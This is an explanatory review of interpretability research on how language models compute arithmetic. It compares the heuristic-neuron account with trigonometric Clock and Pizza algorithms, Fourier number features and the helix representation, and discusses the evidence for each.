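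Most answers stayed correct when a whole heuristic was removed. Nikankin and colleagues explain this partly by redundancy, since several other heuristics still support the correct answer. They also found that some neurons do not fire on many prompts that fit their label, so removing those neurons has no effect on those prompts.

In the second experiment, they took a single prompt and listed every heuristic that fit its operands and correct answer. They then removed the neurons that best matched these heuristics. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those associated with heuristics that did not fit the prompt. In all four models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the neurons for the fitting heuristics. The effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

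These experiments are good evidence that the labelled neurons help to produce the answer. The labels can be used to identify neurons that the model needs for a prompt, based only on the numbers in that prompt.

However, the contrast between the two conditions is partly a result of how neurons are labeled. A neuron gets a heuristic's label by being highly active on prompts that fit that heuristic, so setting it to zero changes a lot on those prompts and very little on prompts where its activation was already close to zero. A stricter comparison would remove neurons that belong to unrelated heuristics but are just as active on the prompt, or add just as much to the logit of the correct answer.

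Even with that control, the knock-outs would not distinguish a bag of heuristics from a single algorithm. If a single algorithm used these same neurons, removing the ones most active on 226 - 68 would damage it too.

### Wrong answers

The two accounts do differ in how they explain mistakes: an ensemble should fail through gaps in its coverage, an algorithm through imprecise steps.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They first counted the heuristic neurons associated with each prompt. The prompts it got wrong had more of these neurons on average, which suggests that gaps in heuristic coverage did not cause the mistakes.

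They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its value vector promoted that answer. The total was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the correct answer too weakly, rather than because it has too few of them.

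This is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics. When a model gives a wrong answer, another token has outscored the correct one, so almost any account would predict weaker support for the correct answer. An algorithm that added angles imprecisely would produce the same difference. The first test distinguished better between the accounts, and its result went against the simplest version of the ensemble account. A further comparison would measure how strongly the same neurons promoted the model's wrong answer, since the outcome depends on the margin between the two answers' scores.

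The other models made far more mistakes. These are their accuracies on the bare prompts with operands up to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The circuit experiments used only prompts that a model answered correctly, which for subtraction in Pythia is one prompt in 25. The results for Pythia and GPT-J therefore describe how these models solve the minority of problems that they can answer correctly in this format. Accuracy on division is higher in the two older models mainly because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0. GPT-J's 23 percent on addition is also far below the 80.5 percent that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured with instructions in the prompt and operands below 100,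 so the two papers' findings about GPT-J come from quite different conditions.

### Heuristics during training

A model might learn an algorithm early in training and replace it with heuristics later, or the other way round. To look for this, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They analysed a copy from every 10,000 steps between step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic reasonably well, and step 143,000, the end of training.

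The heuristics developed gradually. In each successive copy, more of the final model's heuristic neurons already had their final labels. The earlier copies also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but the neurons that kept theirs until the end accounted, on average, for 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution.

Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the prompt-by-prompt knock-out on each copy, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Removing 25 associated neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. On their project page, they conclude that another mechanism, based on an algorithm, is unlikely.

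Pythia's accuracy did not survive the knock-out of the labelled neurons, so the model probably has no second mechanism in other neurons that is strong enough to answer alone. But the knock-out would also have disabled an algorithm carried out by the labelled neurons, so the experiment doesn't rule one out. The analysis starts when the model can already do some arithmetic, so it doesn't show how the ability first arose. The gradual increase in the number of labelled neurons is also compatible with a slowly improving algorithm.

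### Could one formula produce all the labels?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the heuristic types, which may not match the ones the model uses. This is a serious problem for the argument because the same neuron often fits several descriptions.

Neuron 8806, which promotes 0 when the operands are equal, as in 68 - 68, is an example. Two numbers are equal exactly when their difference is 0, so in subtraction the labels "identical operands" and "the result is 0" cover the same prompts, and the neuron has both. Its other top tokens are small numbers such as 006, 002 and 004, so it may simply respond to small results rather than being a special trick for equal operands, which a general method of subtraction wouldn't need.

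Nikankin and colleagues' examples for addition also list neuron 9208 in layer 31 under several labels: results between 240 and 270, results between 250 and 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place. The ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259. The labels all approximate this one pattern, so the number of labels is a poor guide to the number of rules.

The matching algorithm has a further limitation, which is that it uses only the order in which a neuron ranks the prompts. Imagine a neuron whose activation is a wave in the result $r$, cut off at zero:

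$$\alpha(r) = \max\left(0, \cos\frac{2\pi(r-8)}{10}\right)$$

The neuron's activation is highest for results that end in 8, lower for those that end in 7 or 9, and zero for those that end in 3. If its value vector promotes the same answers, its highest-ranked prompts are exactly those whose result ends in 8, so it gets a perfect score of 1 for the digit pattern "ends in 8". Nine more neurons with the same formula, each with a different digit in place of the 8, would get nine more labels, and the list would contain ten separate rules that all come from one formula.

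A neuron whose activation follows a slower wave can be labeled a range heuristic. If the activation peaks at a result of 165 and repeats only every 600, the highest-ranked prompts are those with results from 150 to 180, and the score is again 1. Yet the activation at 200 is still 93 percent of its peak. The heat maps are better evidence than the labels because they show how quickly a neuron's activation falls off at the edge of a range. Fitting formulas to the activations of real neurons can test whether they follow such waves.

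The multiple-results type in division is harder to derive from a single neat formula, since no familiar method of division would use a neuron that promotes 4, 5 and 7 but not 6. This makes it some of the better evidence for genuine shortcuts. However, Nikankin and colleagues took the set of results from the neuron's own highest-ranked prompts, which weakens the evidence because it partly guarantees a good match between the neuron and the rule.

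The most important gap is that Nikankin and colleagues do not trace which neurons feed into which. They list the neurons and measure the effect of removing them. In an electronic adder, for example, each logic gate follows a simple rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". A list of the gates would look like a bag of simple rules, even though the chip runs a single algorithm, because the list leaves out how the gates are connected.

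Their own results suggest that some neurons depend on others rather than all contributing to the answer in parallel, because indirect heuristics write features that later layers use. A neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180 also needs an input that already depends on 226 and 68 together. By the time it fires, the model has worked out the result at least roughly, and the label "range heuristic" doesn't explain how. The bag of heuristics therefore explains how the model turns partial information about the result into a single token more completely than it explains where that information comes from.

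### Is the neuron the right unit?

The whole analysis assumes that a single neuron does something describable, which many interpretability researchers have doubted. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, each meant to represent one thing.

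If arithmetic neurons are polysemantic, a label such as "result between 150 and 180" may describe only part of what a neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues plotted activations only on arithmetic prompts, so their heat maps would not show whether the same neuron also fires for other things, such as years or prices.

Several studies from 2026 give more support to using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shaped outlines in general, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, an IBTimes UK report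 on the essay.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also objected that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it.

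The distinction between positive and negative poles matters for the arithmetic neurons because activations in a Llama model can be negative. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its value vector, which raises the scores of the tokens that the vector lowers when the activation is positive. Nikankin and colleagues' method accounts for this in direct heuristics by multiplying the activation by the logit of the correct answer. For indirect heuristics, it uses only the highest activations, so it could mislabel a neuron whose main effect occurs at strongly negative values.

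*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" through its negative activations. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

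By this standard, the direct heuristics are better supported than the indirect ones. The label "promotes results between 150 and 180" is based on both the neuron's activation and its output. The label "second operand ends in 8" is based only on activation and can't be checked against the neuron's top tokens. To find out what neuron 360 contributes, researchers would have to trace its output through the later neurons that use it as input.

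Shone and Dunlap also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Arithmetic looks similarly robust, since Llama 3 8B kept most of its accuracy when Nikankin and colleagues removed a single heuristic.

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons in general have one main role or several. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

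Even perfectly readable neurons would not settle the dispute about arithmetic. If a model adds numbers by adding angles, it represents the sum as a point on a circle, and many neurons can each supply part of that point's two coordinates. The neurons represent the angle only as a group, so a researcher could correctly label each one, as "ends in 8" or "between 150 and 180", without noticing the angle.

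## Small models trained on modular addition: known algorithms that look alike

Nobody can list everything that an 8-billion-parameter model does with two numbers, but researchers can come much closer with a tiny transformer trained only on modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face, the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

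With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, each with 113 possible answers. A researcher can run every problem and record every activation and all 1.4 million output scores, so any proposed algorithm has to match the model's complete behaviour. In a one-layer model, attention and the neurons each act once, and no later layer can change the result. These small models are therefore a good test of interpretability methods, but researchers still disagree about how many algorithms they have found.

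### The Clock: adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the possible input pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others, and got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

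The procedure they found in the trained model later became known as the Clock. Let $p$ be the modulus, pick a whole number $k$, and set $w = 2\pi k/p$. The model represents the number $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, and $k$ determines how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around it. To add $a$ and $b$, the model needs the point at angle $w(a+b)$, which it can get by multiplying coordinates:

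$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close $c$ lies to that point:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc$$

The values $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed weights, so this last step is a weighted sum. The score is 1 for the correct remainder and lower for every other answer. The model doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because adding $p$ to a number moves it a whole number of times around the circle, back to the same point.

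With a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers. For $k = 1$ and $p = 113$, it scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.998. The model of Nanda and colleagues widens the gap by adding the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

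The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A formula with five weights, one per circle, explained 95 percent of the variance in the 1.4 million scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores worsened performance, and removing everything else improved it. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values didn't change accuracy. A trained model can therefore contain wave-shaped neurons that could be mistaken for many separate heuristics.

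Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the algorithm developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the five frequencies gradually took over from memorised answers, but performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. It then improved suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the rest of the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of tracking in a controlled setting. In this case a single algorithm formed gradually, much as the heuristic neurons in Pythia did.

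### The Pizza: averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention uses equal weights that are the same for every input, so it can only add the two numbers' vectors together. Both models arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task perfectly.

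The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Ordinary attention can do this if a head's weight on one number varies with the other. Constant attention cannot, so the model has to start from the average of the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. Their average lies inside the circle, and the averages for all pairs with the same remainder lie on one line through the centre. The possible answers divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza.

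The direction of the average gives half the angle the model needs, so the neurons have to double it. They can do so without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every angle $t$. The neurons in these models are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative, and two of them are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score for answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

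This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The factor is the same for every $c$, so it usually changes the gap between the correct answer's score and the others, but not which answer scores highest.

The exception is a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Take a circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees, and four pairs whose sum ends in 7:

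| Pair | Difference | Clock score for 7 | Pizza score for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.59 |

The numbers 1 and 6 lie at 36 and 216 degrees, opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives all ten answers a score of 0. The average of 2 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 9 rather than 7, so the two problems cannot be distinguished from the average alone. The Clock algorithm adds 36 and 216 to get 252 degrees, the position of 7, and gives 7 the full score.

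With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The constant-attention model compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, accuracy was 32.8 percent. It rose to 91.4 percent with three circles and to 100 percent with six. The additional three circles had twice the angle between consecutive numbers, which brought nearly opposite numbers close together.

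Each Pizza circle therefore fails systematically on some inputs, and the model compensates by combining circles, which Zhong and colleagues call ensembling. A trigonometric algorithm can thus have gaps in coverage, even though such gaps might seem typical of a bag of heuristics.

### Measuring the difference

The circular embeddings and the perfect accuracy were equally compatible with both algorithms. What separated them was the correct answer's score, which should depend on $a-b$ for the Pizza but not for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance:

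$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of correct scores among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread of correct scores among all pairs}}$$

"Spread" means standard deviation. If the score depends only on the difference between the numbers, pairs with the same difference have the same score and $q$ is 0. If the difference is irrelevant, $q$ is close to 1. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the ordinary one. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same score, making the ratio 0 divided by 0. For Clock-like models, $q$ therefore describes the leftover variation.

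Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. If the model uses only the sum of the two embeddings, changing either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on $b$. For one exact Clock circle, the similarity between the two responses is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which is −1 for 1 and 6 and averages 0 over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured 99.37 percent for the constant-attention model and 33.36 percent for the ordinary one. The ordinary model's result is too low for a pure Pizza but well above what a pure Clock would give.

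Zhong and colleagues then trained many models between these two extremes. They replaced each head's attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. At $\alpha = 0$ attention is constant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary. Models with low attention rates mostly had Pizza-like measurements and models with high rates mostly had Clock-like ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider models switched at a higher attention rate, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some models near the boundary use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

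The constant-attention models show that a transformer can add by trigonometry without multiplying anything in attention. This matters for Llama 3 8B, whose attention heads seem mainly to deliver the operands. If L15H13 and L16H21 turned out only to copy the two numbers, that would count against a Clock that multiplies in attention, but not against a Pizza or a Clock that multiplies in the MLPs.

### When the better fit is the wrong algorithm

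Zhong and colleagues also tested how well each formula predicted the constant-attention model's scores. With only one circle left in the embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

The result can be reversed for a complete model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) fitted both formulas to all the scores of another constant-attention model. The Clock formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula, even though attention in this model could not multiply.

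Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a small second wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. It contributes a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is strongest in the correct answer's favour exactly where the Pizza's own signal disappears. Suppose this term has a weight of 0.4. The factor multiplying the Clock's score is then

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| - 0.4\cos(w(a-b))$$

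For 1 and 6 this equals 0.4 instead of 0, and for other pairs it lies between 0.4 and about 0.7. The total scores therefore look much like those of a Clock model, even though this model computes them by averaging and correcting for the gaps. A formula can closely fit a model's output and still describe the wrong mechanism, so any algorithm inferred mainly from a good fit warrants caution.

### How many crude neurons make one algorithm

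Yip and colleagues also explained how the neurons double the angle, which earlier work had checked only by running every input. Each neuron has a preferred direction $\phi$. It fires when the average of the two points lies within 90 degrees of that direction, and promotes answers near the angle $2\phi$. On its own, such a neuron looks like a crude heuristic that fires for about half of all problems and favours about half of the possible answers.

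If the preferred directions are evenly spread around the circle, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} - \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc - 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The neurons act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the neurons' contributions differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 percent. They trained another 150 models and found the same pattern in most of them.

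*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a simpler network without attention. It describes the network's method as majority voting, in which every neuron gives a biased signal and the biases cancel when the directions are evenly spread. It also proves that, in an idealised version of the network, the correct answer gets the largest boost and twice either input gets a boost half as large. With modulus 23, for example, the network given 5 + 9 boosts 14 most, followed by 10 and 18. Its wrong answers should therefore be 10 or 18, whereas a set of rules about the size of the result would produce near misses such as 13 and 15.

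Overlapping neurons whose combined outputs favor the correct answer over wrong ones are central to the bag-of-heuristics explanation. Small networks trained on modular addition also have such neurons, but these networks follow a single formula. The evidence for the formula is in how the neurons relate to each other. Their preferred directions are evenly spaced, and each output angle is twice the corresponding input angle. A collection of independent rules would not produce these regularities.

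### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of one scheme. It starts from neurons whose input is the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Suppose the modulus is 66 and each wave has 11 peaks. The waves then repeat every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 1, 7 and 13. Numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 6 form a coset.

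With modulus 67, 11 peaks no longer fit evenly. A wave that equals 1 at the number 0 equals 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18, so the neuron responds similarly but not identically to these numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and a few frequencies together identify it. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which a number's remainders after division by several suitable numbers determine the number.

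They tested the idea on networks without attention and on transformers with constant or ordinary attention, with one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus $p$, as their theory predicts. In one version of their estimate, a network needs about $\ln p$ frequencies for an even chance of a clear margin between right and wrong answers. For $p = 113$ that is 4.7, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. Networks trained with modulus 66 also tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

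In every architecture, almost all first-layer neurons fitted the simple two-wave description. In the later layers of deeper transformers, many neurons also contained waves in $a+b$, so describing them required extra terms.

The scheme unifies the two algorithms partly because it is broad. The proof that neurons fire on approximate cosets applies to any neuron with sinusoidal inputs, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can implement the scheme. The Clock and the Pizza still give different scores for 1 and 6. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on what the explanation is for. The shared scheme explains why both handle unseen pairs and why they need several frequencies, but predicting which problems a damaged model will fail on requires knowing how the two differ.

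In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, go further and argue that the Clock described by Zhong and colleagues doesn't occur naturally in these models. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's inputs across all pairs of numbers. A Pizza would produce a filled disc, while a Clock that had already added the angles in attention would produce a circle, because all pairs with the same answer would land on the same point.

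They found a disc in models with constant attention and in models with ordinary attention, including the model that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. They trained 703 one-layer models of each architecture and compared where the neurons responded most strongly. The two kinds of transformer differed only slightly, and neurons in both responded most when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle. A network that received the two vectors side by side, instead of added together, produced a clearly different shape, so the method can detect differences.

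Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two earlier measures using every combination of inputs and answers. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well and distance irrelevance less well, but on each measure the scores of some models of the two kinds overlapped. They acknowledge that a few neurons in the ordinary transformers respond to $a+b$ directly, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplying.

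The evidence that constant-attention models use the Pizza algorithm is strong, since their architecture prevents attention from multiplying the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, and their scores depend on $a-b$ as the Pizza formula predicts. The evidence that ordinary transformers use a pure Clock is weaker than it looked in 2023. In the model of Yip and colleagues, the neurons' input forms a disc, yet the output scores are Clock-like, so "Clock" may describe ordinary transformers' scores better than it describes how they compute them.

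Researchers haven't settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this work to modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as different solutions but also cites the framework that unifies them. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) still treat the Clock as the standard solution for a one-layer transformer, but note that other setups can produce other algorithms.

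### Why pretrained models may differ

Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim that pretrained models use the Clock extends these findings to a different setting, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. A circle with period 10 gives only the last digit of 226 - 68, which is 8, so the model needs other information to choose 158 over 148 or 168. Longer periods can supply it, but so can a rough estimate of the answer's size, which has no equivalent in modular addition.

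Small models are also trained differently from language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their model on the same pairs 40,000 times with strong weight decay. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, it never learned to handle unseen pairs. These conditions favour a compact algorithm over stored answers. A language model learns arithmetic from scattered examples and uses the same weights for everything else in its training text, so it may keep several partial methods that each work well enough.

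Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular arrangements as a robust regularity across studies. McCracken and colleagues explain some of the non-circular shapes as plots that pair waves of two different frequencies. This probably doesn't account for all the exceptions, because the criterion tests each wave separately and a mismatched pair could still meet it.

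Learning other tasks can also change how a model represents numbers. Riemenschneider and Frank trained small transformers on arithmetic in two artificial languages that shared no symbols. When the models learned only modular addition, the vectors for the same answer in the two languages were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843. Language models are trained on text that uses numbers in dates, prices and quantities as well as in sums, so many tasks besides addition may shape how they represent numbers.

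The measurement that revealed the Pizza algorithm is also harder to interpret in a pretrained model. Researchers can check whether the model's score for 100 differs between 50 + 50 and 3 + 97, but the first sum is probably much more common in training text. A higher score for 50 + 50 could therefore come from familiarity rather than from the distance between the two numbers on a circle. Familiarity can't explain such a difference in the small models, because they treat every number as an arbitrary symbol and see every training pair equally often.

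## Fitting a formula: the evidence that models add by rotating circles

Language models represent numbers with the same kind of waves that researchers found in small models trained on modular addition. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) published early evidence of this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The model then solved 99.74 percent of the sums they had held back for testing.

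Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Some layers promoted every number close to the answer, 108. The researchers call this approximation. Other layers promoted every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The researchers call this classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers.

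They then used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of scores as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each wave. The scores contained long waves and a few strong short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007 percent lower at 109, so it locates the answer roughly. A wave with a period of 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest at 109, which separates the two numbers as sharply as possible, but it also peaks at 208.

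To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

With long waves filtered out of the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. With short waves filtered out of attention, they were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly finds its remainders. The filtering shows that the waves matter, but not where the model computes them, because an attention head that adds a wave to the output may just be passing on a remainder from an earlier MLP.

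Pretraining seems to supply the short waves. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from scratch reached only 94.4 percent accuracy and showed no strong short waves, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached 54 percent accuracy from scratch, but 100 percent when Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed number embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) from a pretrained model.

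They also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. In GPT-J, 93 percent of errors were multiples of 10. Any method that handles the last digit separately could produce such errors, including column addition with a forgotten carry. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view" because many other features and heuristics contribute, including heuristics that rely on the Fourier features.

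### Why different models learn similar waves

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, and no larger set of top frequencies matched perfectly. This might suggest that the models also share an algorithm.

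Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Convergent Evolution*. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The spikes even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. These counts don't come from a model doing arithmetic, so a spike alone is not evidence of an arithmetic algorithm.

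Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). For remainders after division by 10, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. On those of an LSTM, an older type of network, it did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

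They prove that a linear probe can't recover the remainder without a spike, but that even a large spike doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a model represented each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 7 would then average 1 more than numbers ending in 6, and this regular rise would create a clear spike at period 10. But 37, 46 and 55 would all have the value 10, so their last digits would be indistinguishable. There are 19 possible digit sums, and guessing the last digit from the sum can be right for only one number per sum, so the guesses would be right for at most 19 of the 100 numbers.

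Models learn usable remainders partly from the contexts in which numbers appear. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the spikes remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between texts, which broke their connection with the surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29.

Models trained only on addition did not reliably learn the usual waves when answers went up to 999 and each was a single token, which fits what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL. Models did learn the waves reliably from nine-digit numbers split into groups of three digits. Apart from the carry, each group of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, so computing remainders helps with the task. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15 instead of base 10, the models learned remainders for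 3, 5 and 15. Two models may therefore have similar waves because they share the same text, tokens and number system, even if they add in different ways.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark also began with a Fourier transform, but went on to test whether the model uses the waves it reveals. They proposed that the vector at the position of a number $a$ follows the formula

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

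$B(a)$ contains nine values: the number $a$ itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles. They fitted the matrix $C$ by regression, and it assigns each value a direction in the model's vector space. A circle combined with a straight line traces a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix.

A model could add 37 and 45 by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 45 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles 133.2 and 162 add up to 295.2 degrees, the position of 82. The linear part of the representation distinguishes 82 from 182, which has the same position on both circles.

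Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because the Fourier transform spiked there, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, so they treat the Fourier analysis as preliminary. They fitted the helix only to numbers below 100, since GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The 226 in "226 - 68 =" is therefore outside the range they fitted.

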